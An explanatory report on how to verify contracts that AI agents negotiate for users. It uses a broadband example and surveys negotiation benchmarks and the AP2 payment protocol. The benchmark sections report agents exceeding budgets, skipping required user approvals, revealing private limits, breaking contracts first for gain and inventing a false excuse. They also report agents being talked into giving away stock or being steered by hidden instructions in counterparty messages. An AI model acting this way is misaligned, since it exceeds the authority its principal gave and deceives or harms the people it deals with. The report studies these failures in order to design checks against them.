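# Verifying agreements that AI agents negotiate on the fly for their users

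## What has to be checked, by whom and when

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts for a person or organisation by writing messages, filling in forms, bargaining and paying. That person or organisation is its principal, or the user if the principal is a consumer. The other side is the counterparty, which may have its own agent. Two agents can agree on bespoke terms, which they write for a single agreement while negotiating it, instead of using the standard form a company gives every customer. Those terms may take effect before any human has read them. Verifying the agreement means establishing that it stays within what the principal authorised, in a way that convinces people who have no reason to trust the agent.

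Machines took part in contracts long before AI agents did. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin starts with the example of a parking machine, where the operator sets the terms in advance and the customer accepts them by paying. With airline pricing software, the seller may not know the exact price at the moment of sale, and in algorithmic share trading neither side knows it. All of this software follows rules that its owners programmed. A language-model agent uses something closer to judgement to agree terms, and it can negotiate the clauses as well as the price.

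### What agents already buy and negotiate

Companies give AI the most autonomy with routine contracts. According to MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items, within guardrails and without human approval. The chipmaker AMD has a tool that marks up non-disclosure agreements by itself.

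Meta launched Muse, a consumer agent of this kind, in September 2026. By Meta's count, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada created a Muse agent in its first month and a half. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists negotiating on a person's behalf among the agent's functions and states that Muse asks the person before it makes a purchase. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired man in Houston who had Muse make phone calls for him. It cancelled one subscription and negotiated a lower price for another, which saves him about $500 a year.

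Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports a March 2026 survey in which regular users of AI answer engines named completing a purchase as the thing they did least there. OpenAI appears to have dropped the checkout it had built into ChatGPT. Walmart and Gap disagree over who should control checkout, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that many agent platforms still do not operate fully independently, and that providers add confirmation prompts and limits on purchase size.

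*Project Deal* (2026), an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, let agents close deals without anyone confirming them. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 employees, each for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what price. The answers became the written instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted listings, negotiated and closed deals in ordinary language, without a fixed protocol. One agent asked for about $75 for an old folding bike, another offered $55 and pointed to the worn tyres, and they agreed on $65. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met and exchanged the goods. Anthropic adds in a footnote that this is not how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world.

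Agents negotiate a service contract in the same way, but with more terms to settle. One agent sends a draft, and the other accepts some terms and changes others. They trade a lower price for a longer commitment, and stop when both accept the same text.

### Why the user cannot simply read everything

A user who reads each draft has delegated very little. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) argue more generally in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that having a person approve every action defeats much of the purpose of delegation. Reading only the final text takes less time, but a company whose system closes dozens of supplier deals at once would need someone to read each one.

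People also start to approve by reflex when an agent asks them about every small action, a problem that Meta's executives were mindful of, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse therefore asks about the more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Users can restrict a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

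There is also some evidence that people who review a finished deal miss what is wrong with it. Anthropic ran copies of its market in which some employees had a weaker model as their agent. The weaker model sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $38, while the stronger one got $65. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the even point. This was a small pilot among colleagues, and it measured price, not hidden clauses. It also shows a weakness in all the checks that follow. A seller's minimum of $30 would have allowed both prices, so a check against the user's limits can pass a poor bargain.

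### A broadband contract

In the example used throughout, a user wants home broadband and gives an agent four conditions: a price of at most €40 a month, a minimum term of at most 12 months, a total of at most €480 over that term, and no sale of browsing data. The supplier's agent can propose discounts, price rises later in the term and one-off fees. It also proposes an arbitration clause, which would send any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, though the user never mentioned arbitration.

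Twelve months at €40 comes to exactly €480, so a full-length contract at full price leaves no room for a fee. The supplier's agent might make the following four offers, all for 12 months, without data sales and with the arbitration clause.

| Monthly price | One-off fee | Total | Within the stated limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €32 for six months, then €38 | €45 | €465 | Yes |
| €35 for six months, then €41 | none | €456 | No, €41 is over the monthly limit |
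| €39 throughout | €30 | €498 | No, over the total |
| €34, with one rise of up to 15% allowed after month six | €45 | up to €483.60 | No, the largest permitted rise breaks the total |

The last row is the one a tired reader would approve by mistake. The total goes over the limit only if the supplier applies the largest rise allowed, and even then the excess is just €3.60 and the monthly price is only €39.10.

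### Three questions about four things

The authorised set, A, contains all the agreements the user has in fact permitted the agent to make. The mandate, M, records the agent's limits in a form that others can check. Payment systems for agents already use signed records of this sort, called payment mandates. M also defines a set, which contains the agreements that satisfy every limit in it. The contract space, C, contains all the agreements the agent could conclude with the templates, clauses and values available to it. Lowercase c stands for one concluded agreement.

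For the broadband user, let n be the minimum term in months, p₁ to pₙ the monthly prices and f the sum of all fees. Then M contains every agreement for which

- n ≤ 12,
- each monthly price is at most 40,
- p₁ + … + pₙ + f ≤ 480, and
- the supplier may not sell browsing data.

People easily run together three different questions about these sets:

- Is this agreement within the mandate (c ∈ M)?
- Is every agreement the agent could reach within the mandate (C ⊆ M)?
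- Is everything the mandate permits something the user really authorised (M ⊆ A)?

The user needs the agreed deal c to be in A, the set of deals they would accept. It will be if c is in the mandate M and M is inside A. If C, the set of deals the agent can reach, is inside M, nobody needs to check each deal against the mandate. The mandate can safely be narrower than A. A user who would happily have taken 13 months at €25 loses that deal under a 12-month limit. This costs the user money, but the agent stays within its authority.

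A computer can determine whether c is in M once the terms are formal. Terms are formal here if each one is stored in a field with a definite type (a number of months, an amount in euros, a yes or no) and each limit is a condition on those fields. The table above shows four such checks.

Checking whether C is inside M takes more work, because the check must cover agreements that nobody has made yet. Suppose the supplier's template allows 21 whole-euro prices for each half of the year, ten possible fees, two contract lengths, and a yes or no on both arbitration and data sales. That makes 35,280 contracts, which a program can test in a moment. With prices in cents and a few dozen more clauses, there are too many contracts to test one by one, so a proof is needed. A program can always settle the question when the conditions only add and compare amounts, as they do here. No general method exists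 for contracts that take the form of arbitrary programs. Where agents bargain in free prose, as they did at Anthropic, C is not defined precisely enough to check in advance, so somebody has to translate each finished agreement into fields and test it separately.

Comparing M with A is a different kind of task, because A depends on what the user meant and no file contains it. For example, M applies the €40 limit to the recurring price, so the first offer in the table passes, even though the first bill, which includes the €45 fee, comes to €77. The user may have meant either the recurring price or the bill. The arbitration clause is harder still, because M has no condition about it, so an offer passes with or without the clause. A stricter mandate could exclude whatever it does not mention, but broadband contracts also have clauses on equipment, notice and governing law, so an agent under that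 mandate could hardly sign anything.

In Anthropic's market, one employee's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. The interviews had been short and did not always bring out much detail. A purchase like that can satisfy every recorded limit and still be one the buyer would not have made himself. Which? (2026), the British consumer organisation, told the regulator Ofcom that an agent might pick telecoms packages that look like good value but contain no contract flexibility. Such a package would not suit a broadband user who expects to move house in the spring but did not think to say so.

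Someone can show the user sample contracts and ask which are acceptable. Each answer compares M with A for one contract. If the user rejects a contract that M permits, M is too wide. Approvals cannot prove that M is narrow enough, because the user might still reject a permitted contract outside the sample. The user may also have had no view on arbitration until asked, in which case there was no earlier permission or refusal to discover. Better enforcement does not solve these problems, because enforcing the clauses "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing", as Ciliberto and colleagues put it.

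### Who checks, and when

The principal knows A best but has the least time to read contracts. An auditor is someone other than the principal who examines the agreement or its records, such as a company's compliance staff, an outside firm or a regulator. An auditor who has formal versions of M, C and c can recompute, without trusting either agent, whether c is in M and whether C is inside M. The auditor has at best indirect evidence about whether M matches A, such as the user's original request.

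A court rules on whether the agreement binds the user. A finding that c lies outside M is relevant to that ruling but does not settle it, because courts consider apparent authority (what the counterparty could reasonably believe from the principal's conduct) as well as actual authority (the power the principal gave). An agreement inside M can also fail to bind the user if consumer law forbids one of its terms.

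Before negotiation starts, the user can still reword the mandate, and an auditor can test the whole contract space and have the supplier's template narrowed. Once the agents have a final text c, a program can compare it with M, and a failed comparison can still stop the deal. That opportunity may pass without any human noticing. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted, as suggesting that two automated agents can form a binding contract with no human review on either side. After a dispute begins, it is too late for a check to stop the deal, and someone has to show which mandate was in force and which wording the agents accepted.

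### Hashes, signatures, proofs and smart contracts

A hash helps to show that a file has not changed. It is a short string of fixed length that a public procedure computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one character, such as €34 to €35 in the broadband contract, gives a completely different one. The procedure is designed to make it infeasible in practice to find two files with the same hash. If the user, the supplier and an auditor each kept the hash of the mandate on the day of the deal, none of them can later swap in another version unnoticed.

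A digital signature also provides evidence of who signed. The signer holds two matching keys, one secret and one public. A program combines the secret key with the document (normally with its hash) to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. A valid signature shows that a person or agent with access to the secret key signed exactly this text. It does not show that the user read the text, because an agent that holds the key can sign without the user's involvement.

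Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system or document meets a precisely stated condition in every case covered. Suppose the supplier narrows its template to 12-month contracts with a starting monthly price p of at most €34, one rise after month six by a fraction r of at most 10%, fees f of at most €40 and no data sales. The total is 6p + 6p(1 + r) + f. It increases with p, r and f, so it is at most €468.40, when all three are at their maximum. The highest monthly price is €37.40. Every contract the template allows therefore lies inside M, whether or not anyone ever negotiates it. The proof covers arbitration only to the extent that M does.

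A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and it holds or moves assets according to its code. It applies after the agreement becomes binding. One could hold the user's €480 in digital money, release each month's price to the supplier and block any payment over €40. But a smart contract controls only what happens on the blockchain, as Ciliberto and colleagues point out when distinguishing their own method from it, and the sale of someone's browsing data happens elsewhere.

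## How often agents agree to terms outside their instructions

How much checking an agreement needs depends partly on how often agents break their limits when nobody checks. Researchers measure this by giving an agent a private limit, letting it bargain, and comparing the deal with that limit. The limit is usually a single number, such as a budget, so the mandate M has one condition and breaches are easy to count.

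### Budgets and cost floors

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one agent buy and another sell 50 real products, including vehicles, electronics and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and it was told not to sell for less. The buyer was told three times in its instructions not to exceed its budget. Each pair bargained over every product at five budgets: 20% above retail, retail, halfway between retail and wholesale, wholesale, and 20% below wholesale. At the lowest budget, no price satisfies both limits, so the agents should walk away. After each round, another model, GPT-4o, read the conversation, recorded the latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted.

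Nine models took both roles. The table gives breaches as a percentage of all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal.

| Model | Bought over budget (%) | Sold below cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
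| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |

Buyers went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price. Across those three budgets, the average over-budget rate is two-thirds higher than in the table, at about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5% for o4-mini. GPT-4o-mini's rate is low partly because it closed few deals of any kind.

With low budgets, some weak buyers, especially Qwen2.5-7B, kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the talks hit the maximum of 30 rounds. These deadlocks don't break the buyer's budget limit, but they waste computing that somebody pays for.

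All nine models are now old. The newest came out in April 2025, and by August 2026 researchers were testing GPT-5.6. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 12 newer models, with GPT-4o-mini for comparison. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, the agent haggles over one price with a simulated counterparty. The evaluators know the counterparty's private limit, urgency and bargaining style, but the agent has to guess them. A language model writes the counterparty's messages but doesn't choose its moves.

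Each agent played the same 1,800 episodes, generated from fixed random seeds. In 600 of them, the buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum. The simulator never accepts a price beyond its own limit, so any agreement in those episodes must violate the agent's limit.

| Model | Closed a deal when one was possible (%) | Share of the available gain won (%) | Episodes with a critical violation (%) |
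|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2 | 60.4 | 2.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1 | 60.1 | 1.50 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1 | 68.6 | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5 | 61.8 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8 | 64.0 | 0.06 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9 | 52.2 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2 | 66.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 63.9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 60.6 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 97.1 | 59.7 | 0 |
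| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 53.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2 | 18.9 | 0 |

An agent commits a critical violation when it goes past its own limit, names a price outside the permitted range or makes an invalid move. Some of these violations never led to a deal. Qwen3.6-Plus committed a critical violation in 37 of its 1,800 episodes, but it agreed to a deal in only one of the 600 episodes where it should have walked away (0.17%). The other 12 models never agreed to a deal when they should have walked away.

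These low rates probably reflect the test as well as the models. GPT-4o-mini also had no violations here, although it sometimes broke its limits in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. In TERMS-Bench, an agent enters its price and its decision to offer, accept or reject in separate fields, which leaves less room for confusion than open conversation. Zero violations in 1,800 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17% (the usual 95% bound is 3 divided by the number of trials), or about 17 breaches in 10,000 similar deals.

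### Limits that change and deals that need approval

Real instructions usually contain more than one number. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) gave agents two thresholds for tasks such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. An agent could accept a good offer by itself, had to ask the user about a middling one, and could never accept one below a minimum. It also needed the user's consent to share some documents. In 30% of the situations, a simulated user tightened the minimum at the third turn.

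Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,435 scenarios each. The models reached 13,755 agreements, 48% of which involved at least one breach of duty.

That figure is much higher than the ones above because it includes cases where the agent told the counterparty something the user wanted kept private. Averaged over the 17 models, the agent revealed the user's limit in 34% of episodes. In 12% it made a deal or shared a document without the required approval, and 5% ended in a deal below the minimum. Only a little over half of the episodes ended in agreement, so about 8% of the agreements were below the minimum.

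After the limits were tightened, 13% of the agreements that agents reached satisfied the old limit but not the new one. A program that checked those agreements against the original mandate would pass all of them.

Gemma-4-31B appears in both benchmarks. It had one violation in 1,800 episodes of TERMS-Bench, but with Liu's fuller instructions it skipped a required approval in 7% of episodes and went below the minimum in 1%. The comparison is rough because Liu turned off the extended reasoning that some models do before they answer, while Zhang and colleagues set it to the maximum where available. Liu also tested no commercial frontier models, so the 48% is not an estimate for the agents most people use.

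### When the counterparty learns the limit

An agent can stay within its spending limit but reveal that limit to the other side. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, sellers often asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and many buyers told them, despite an instruction not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure, and some buyers whose budget was above the retail price paid more than that price without objecting. Only the two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid. Larger budgets also seem to have weakened the bargaining more generally. The average discount shrank as budgets grew, and was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest.

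In one of Liu's scenarios, an agent negotiating with an internet provider asked for a $165 credit and added that the customer would complain to the regulator unless they agreed on at least $145. The deal closed at $145. Liu had programmed the counterparty to offer exactly the agent's limit once the agent revealed it, which is harsher than most current models would be. Against this counterparty, a simple rule-based agent that normally won 70% of the available gain won nothing after adding one sentence that stated its limit.

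All of these deals pass a containment check. An agent that mentions the broadband user's €480 ceiling may come back with a contract for exactly €480.

Counterparties can also hide an instruction to the agent in a message. This raised the breach rate by 16 percentage points, more than any other tactic Liu tested.

### Checking messages while agents bargain

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, put a checking program between two agents that had to divide 100 units of each of two goods. Each agent preferred a different good and valued it twice as highly as the other good. The best joint result gives each agent all of its preferred good, for a combined 400 points. Splitting both goods equally yields 300.

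The researchers ran 30 trials per condition with each of two Llama models. Some pairs talked freely, while others had to put every offer and acceptance into fixed fields, with or without the checking program. The program sent back any message that broke a rule, for example by skipping a turn or changing the deadline.

With structured offers, every pair of agents reached agreement. When the agents talked without them, Llama 4 Scout pairs agreed 93.3% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B pairs at first appeared to agree only 70% of the time, but the software that detected acceptances was faulty, and a corrected run gave 90%. The researchers read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements. In one, an agent had stated the agreed split without using the word "ACCEPT", which the software was looking for. That puts the true rate for Llama 3.1 8B at about 97%, so structured offers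 may have produced only one more agreement in 30 negotiations. Their more certain benefit is that a program can determine whether the agents agreed, and on what.

Verification made the results more consistent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of efficiency (the share of the 400 points achieved) fell from 0.152 to 0.083. With Llama 4 Scout, it fell only from 0.066 to 0.058, and average efficiency fell from 83.5% to 82.8%. The program enforced rules about the form of the bargaining. Neither agent had a budget or any other limit from a user in this task, so the results don't show how many breaches of a mandate such a program would stop.

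In a test on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, Liu used code to check the agent's binding actions before they took effect. The code prevented nearly all the unauthorised agreements, but the agent went on revealing private information as before because the code did not check its messages.

In a second task, Albayaydh and Zhao held an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The item was worth 90 to one bidder and less to the other two, and that bidder won every time with both models. Llama 4 Scout always bid exactly 90. Llama 3.1 8B did so in one trial of 30, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. A bid of 100 is more than the item was worth to the bidder, but checking only who won would not reveal the overbid.

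A third task, in which three agents had to share out five jobs, provides no evidence about verification. The agents agreed in one of 24 trials, and the researchers ran out of their daily quota of model calls before they could run the structured conditions. Their code would also have mistakenly given the agents the same instructions in all of those conditions.

### Agents bargaining for real people

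Field trials come closer to actual use but measure breaches less well. Anthropic recorded 782 deals across the four copies of its staff market, but in its published account it does not report how many fell outside an employee's instructions. In one case it describes, an employee let her agent buy itself a present for under $5, and the agent kept to that limit by offering $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

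Another agent invented an excuse while arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog. It apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was acting as a human would online. Comparing a price with a limit would not catch such a false statement, and in a commercial deal the other side might have relied on it. Liu also cites a second Anthropic pilot, Project Swap, in which the quality of the model again affected prices.

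Staff trading with colleagues have little reason to cheat, but journalists in the Wall Street Journal newsroom pushed a selling agent harder. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that they talked it into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

Visa tested 22 shopping agents in a simulation where they had to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). Another AI agent played the shopper. It had a list of needs, such as a 30-day return window or compatibility with a child's games console, but volunteered only some of them, so the shopping agent had to ask about the rest. The shopping agents succeeded about 57% of the time, and the best two succeeded 82% of the time.

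The remaining 43% includes cases where the agent found nothing suitable, and no one bargained, so it is not a breach rate. It mostly concerns the gap between what a user states (M) and what the user would accept (A). A company that wants a breach rate for its own agents would have to sample its live agreements.

### What a high deal rate leaves out

Developers often report how many negotiations end in a deal. Suppose an agent negotiates 100 times, and in 10 cases no acceptable deal exists. An agent that signs everything has a deal rate of 100% and at least 10 breaches, yet it looks better than an agent that signs only acceptable deals and has a rate of 90%.

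The deal rate is still some indication of a model's general ability. Liu found that ranking the models by deal rate gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how often they served the user faithfully (a rank correlation of 0.90), since the weaker models did badly at both. But the deal rate is a poor guide to any particular agreement. The most faithful model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, closed a deal in 82% of episodes, and 18% of those deals involved a breach.

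A deal can also be within the limit and still be bad. In TERMS-Bench, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed more deals than any other model but won only 52.2% of the available gain, compared with 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, 98.9% of negotiations ended in agreement, and more capable models more reliably avoided contracts that left their own side worse off than no contract.

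Newer models have the same problem when the contract is complicated. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiate 11-week catering contracts. The agents were told to get as much value as possible and had to work out for themselves what each contract was worth. They agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations. By the researchers' calculation, 24 of those contracts (15.1%) left at least one side worse off than if it had walked away.

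### Clauses other than price

The catering contracts were hard to value because ingredient prices could change, food could spoil and deliveries could go missing. When none of this happened at random, every pairing of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of nine pairings did. Clauses that cut the next payment after a short delivery, or let the supplier substitute a dish of equal value, could have helped, but the agents did not add them unless prompted. The broadband contract with a permitted 15% price rise is similarly hard to value because its cost depends on what the supplier does later.

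Most of the experiments in this section record an agreement as a single price, and some deliberately ignore the other terms. Zhu and colleagues used a model to record prices and told it to ignore insurance, warranties and accessories. One example in its instructions is a seller who offers an item for $15,500 and an extended warranty for $1,200. A buyer with a budget of $16,000 who took both would overspend by $700, but the experiment would count the purchase as within budget.

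*From Chats to Markets* (2026) offers a little evidence on terms other than the asking price. In its test, a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but slipped an extreme condition into the contract's wording, such as a right to refunds for a century or a rent frozen for life. Sellers running on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently spotted and refused these clauses. The test was small, though, and the clauses were obviously absurd. An arbitration clause in a broadband contract looks ordinary, and since the user's mandate does not mention arbitration, a researcher could not count an agent's acceptance of it as a breach.

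Agents can also sign an acceptable contract and then break it. Sajja and colleagues gave the same three models ready-made catering contracts and a counterparty that kept its side as long as they kept theirs. Told only to maximise their own side's gain, the agents broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically because it withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. Telling the agents not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced the rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

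## Writing down what the agent may agree to

A user usually starts with a wish in ordinary words, such as "Find me broadband for about €40 a month, and don't tie me in for years." A program cannot compare a contract with that sentence, so somebody has to turn it into a mandate by choosing fields, numbers and dates. Each choice can move the mandate M away from the authorised set A. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) calls this step intent compilation, which turns a partly specified purpose into documents that people can inspect and that bind the agent's actions.

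### From a wish to a mandate

A hard limit is a condition that every permitted agreement must satisfy. It needs a unit, a period and a list of what counts towards it. The broadband user's €480 limit, for example, covers fees and monthly prices over the minimum term, not the calendar year.

Preferences rank the agreements that satisfy the hard limits. The user may want the lowest total cost and, after that, the fastest line. A faster line does not justify a price of €41 if the limit is €40. An agent that picks the slower of two permitted contracts has chosen badly but has stayed within its authority. The word "about" in the user's request could express either a limit or a preference. A user who would pay €42 for a much faster line should record a limit of €42 and a preference for paying less.

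The user may want to decide some matters personally. For example, the agent can discuss an arbitration clause with the supplier but must ask the user before accepting one. Agents in Liu's tests sometimes skipped a required approval, so requiring the user's signature on the exact clause is safer than only telling the agent to ask. A program can check whether that signature exists.

The mandate needs its own expiry date, separate from the length of the contract. A user who wants a 12-month contract might give the agent seven days to find one. The user should also be able to revoke the mandate before then. Revocation works only if whoever checks the mandate looks up its current status before the deal becomes binding, and it does not undo a contract the agent has already concluded. Changing a limit means revoking the current version and issuing a new one, so each version needs a number. Otherwise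 a checker may compare a deal with limits that the user has since tightened.

Several agreements can each satisfy M and still cost too much together. If the agent signed two broadband contracts at €465 each, both would pass the €480 test and the user would owe €930. The mandate therefore needs a limit on the number of contracts or a budget for all of them. Let B be that budget, S the amount already spent and R the amount committed but not yet paid. A new agreement that costs k is permitted only if S + R + k ≤ B. If B is €480, the first contract leaves €15, so the agent may not sign the second.

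The payments company Dakota offers a counter of this kind. Its *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)* describes an interface that reports how much the agent has spent, how much it has earmarked for scheduled payments, and how much remains. Without those figures, nobody would notice an over-budget payment until its due date, when the system would block it and the payee would go unpaid. Dakota also keeps counting past spending against the overall caps after someone amends the mandate.

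If an agent passes part of its task to another agent, the helper should be allowed to agree only to what the original mandate permits, and its permission should expire no later than the original. If there are several helpers, their budgets must add up to no more than what remains of the original budget. Otherwise, two helpers with €480 each could together spend €960, even if neither exceeds the first agent's limit. A user who wants only one broadband contract loses little by forbidding sub-delegation altogether.

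The broadband mandate might then look like this:

| Part of the mandate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hard limits | Minimum term up to 12 months; each monthly price up to €40; total with fees up to €480; no sale of browsing data |
| Preferences | Lowest total cost, then fastest line |
| Reserved for the user | Arbitration, automatic renewal |
| Expiry | Seven days after signing |
| Revocation | At any time before the agent accepts a contract |
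| Cumulative budget | One contract, €480 in all |
| Sub-delegation | None |

### What "€40 a month" means

The entry "each monthly price up to €40" is an interpretation. Suppose a supplier offers three months at €29 and then nine at €42. The user would pay 3 × 29 + 9 × 42 = €465, an average of €38.75 a month, but nine of the months would cost more than €40. Another offer, with six months at €32, six at €38 and a one-off fee of €45, has the same total and average. Whether the limit allows these contracts depends on what it applies to.

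| What must not exceed €40 | €29 for three months, then €42, no fee | €32 for six months, then €38, €45 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly cost, with fees | Allowed (€38.75) | Allowed (€38.75) |
| Each monthly price | Not allowed (€42) | Allowed (€38 at most) |
| Each bill | Not allowed (€42) | Not allowed (first bill €77) |

Asking the user whether they would accept each of the two contracts can separate these readings. A user who would accept both probably means the average. One who would reject the €42 months but accept the fee means the monthly price, and one who would reject both probably means the bill. A user who would accept the €42 months but refuse the fee has a rule that is not in the table, so the mandate needs a separate limit on fees.

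The user's other limits also suggest what "€40 a month" means. If it meant an average with fees included, it would add nothing to the €480 limit on the total for a 12-month contract, because 12 times €40 is €480. It would still matter for shorter contracts, since six months at €50 cost only €300. An average also doesn't show what the user pays after the minimum term. If the contract continues at its last price, a user who forgets to cancel keeps paying €42 a month.

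When nobody can ask the user, the safest entry is a limit of €40 on each bill. If no bill exceeds €40, neither the monthly price nor the average can exceed it, so the contract satisfies all three readings. However, the agent must then turn down the offer with the €45 fee, and probably most offers with a normal installation charge.

### Terms the mandate does not mention

Every contract has terms the user never thought about, so the mandate needs a rule for them. Under "allow unless forbidden", the agent may accept any term that breaks no recorded limit. Under "refuse or ask", the agent may accept only the kinds of terms the mandate lists, and must reject anything else or consult the user.

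If the agent may accept any term that the mandate does not forbid, negotiations stay quick, but any omission can leave the user bound by terms they would not want. The agent could accept arbitration, a compulsory rented router or a right for the supplier to lower the speed. Suppliers also have a reason to move unfavourable conditions into clauses that the mandate does not cover, because no check will catch them there.

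The user loses time when the agent refuses a clause or asks about it. If a draft has 30 clauses and the mandate covers four, the agent could ask the user 26 questions, and the user may soon start approving clauses by reflex. A good offer may also lapse before the user replies.

A mandate can avoid most of these questions by listing ordinary clauses with acceptable values, such as a notice period of up to 30 days and free return of equipment. The agent accepts those clauses by itself and asks the user about any others. The answers then go into the next mandate. This suits a company that buys the same kind of service every month better than a household that signs one broadband contract a year, because the household has few earlier answers to reuse.

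### How AP2 turns limits into signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google first released in 2025, defines a format for signed mandates and rules for checking them. Version 0.2, which *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) dates to April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away.

AP2 uses two kinds of document. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the merchant receives it. A payment mandate covers the payment, and it goes to the credential provider (for example a digital wallet) and sometimes to the card network. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. A user who is present approves closed mandates for one finished purchase. A user who will be away approves open mandates, which contain limits, and the agent signs the closed mandates later. With the user away, the process runs as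 follows:

1. The shopping agent works out what the user wants and drafts the open mandates. AP2 leaves the method to developers.
2. A trusted surface shows the drafts to the user and obtains consent. AP2's *Glossary* defines it as a secure interface that is not agentic, so no language model operates it. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, which stops anyone without the matching secret key from using them.
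3. The agent agrees a purchase with the merchant, and the merchant signs the finished checkout.
4. The agent fills in closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key. Both contain the hash of the signed checkout, so neither fits a different purchase.
5. The merchant checks the checkout mandate and the credential provider checks the payment mandate. Each of them verifies the signatures and compares the closed mandate with every limit in the open one.
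6. If both checks pass, the payment goes ahead. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

In step 2, the user can sign with a digital credential issued by an outside body. Or, as AP2's *Agent Authorization* explains, the agent's provider can sign after its own app obtains the user's consent. Merchants and wallets then have to trust the provider to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach.

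The checks in step 5 must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input, even if the merchant uses a language model to talk to the agent. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* justifies this by assuming that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from misleading an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the limits to bound the damage.

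AP2 makes the merchant responsible for checking whether the user permitted the purchase. Because the merchant wants the sale, an auditor may want to repeat that check from stored copies. The payment limits go to the wallet and payment firms, so the merchant does not need to learn the most the user will pay. The agent also reveals only the entries required for each check. If the user has approved five suppliers, the chosen supplier does not need to see the names of the other four.

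### Which broadband limits fit the standard constraints

AP2 calls each limit a constraint. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two, a list of permitted merchants and a list of permitted items with quantities. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight more:

| Payment constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Amount range | Each payment lies between a minimum and a maximum |
| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones stays within a total |
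| Agent recurrence | Payments keep to a frequency, such as monthly, and to a maximum number if the user sets one |
| Allowed payees | The recipient is on a list |
| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on a list |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | The firm that starts the payment is on a list |
| Execution date | The payment falls between two dates |
| Reference | The payment belongs to a purchase under a particular open checkout mandate |

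These constraints cover the broadband user's limits only in part.

| Broadband limit | Nearest standard constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €40 a month | Amount range | Limits each payment, including any fee in it |
| €480 in total | Budget with agent recurrence | Limits what the agent pays under the mandate, not what the user owes under the contract |
| Minimum term of 12 months | None | No check |
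| No sale of browsing data | None | No check |
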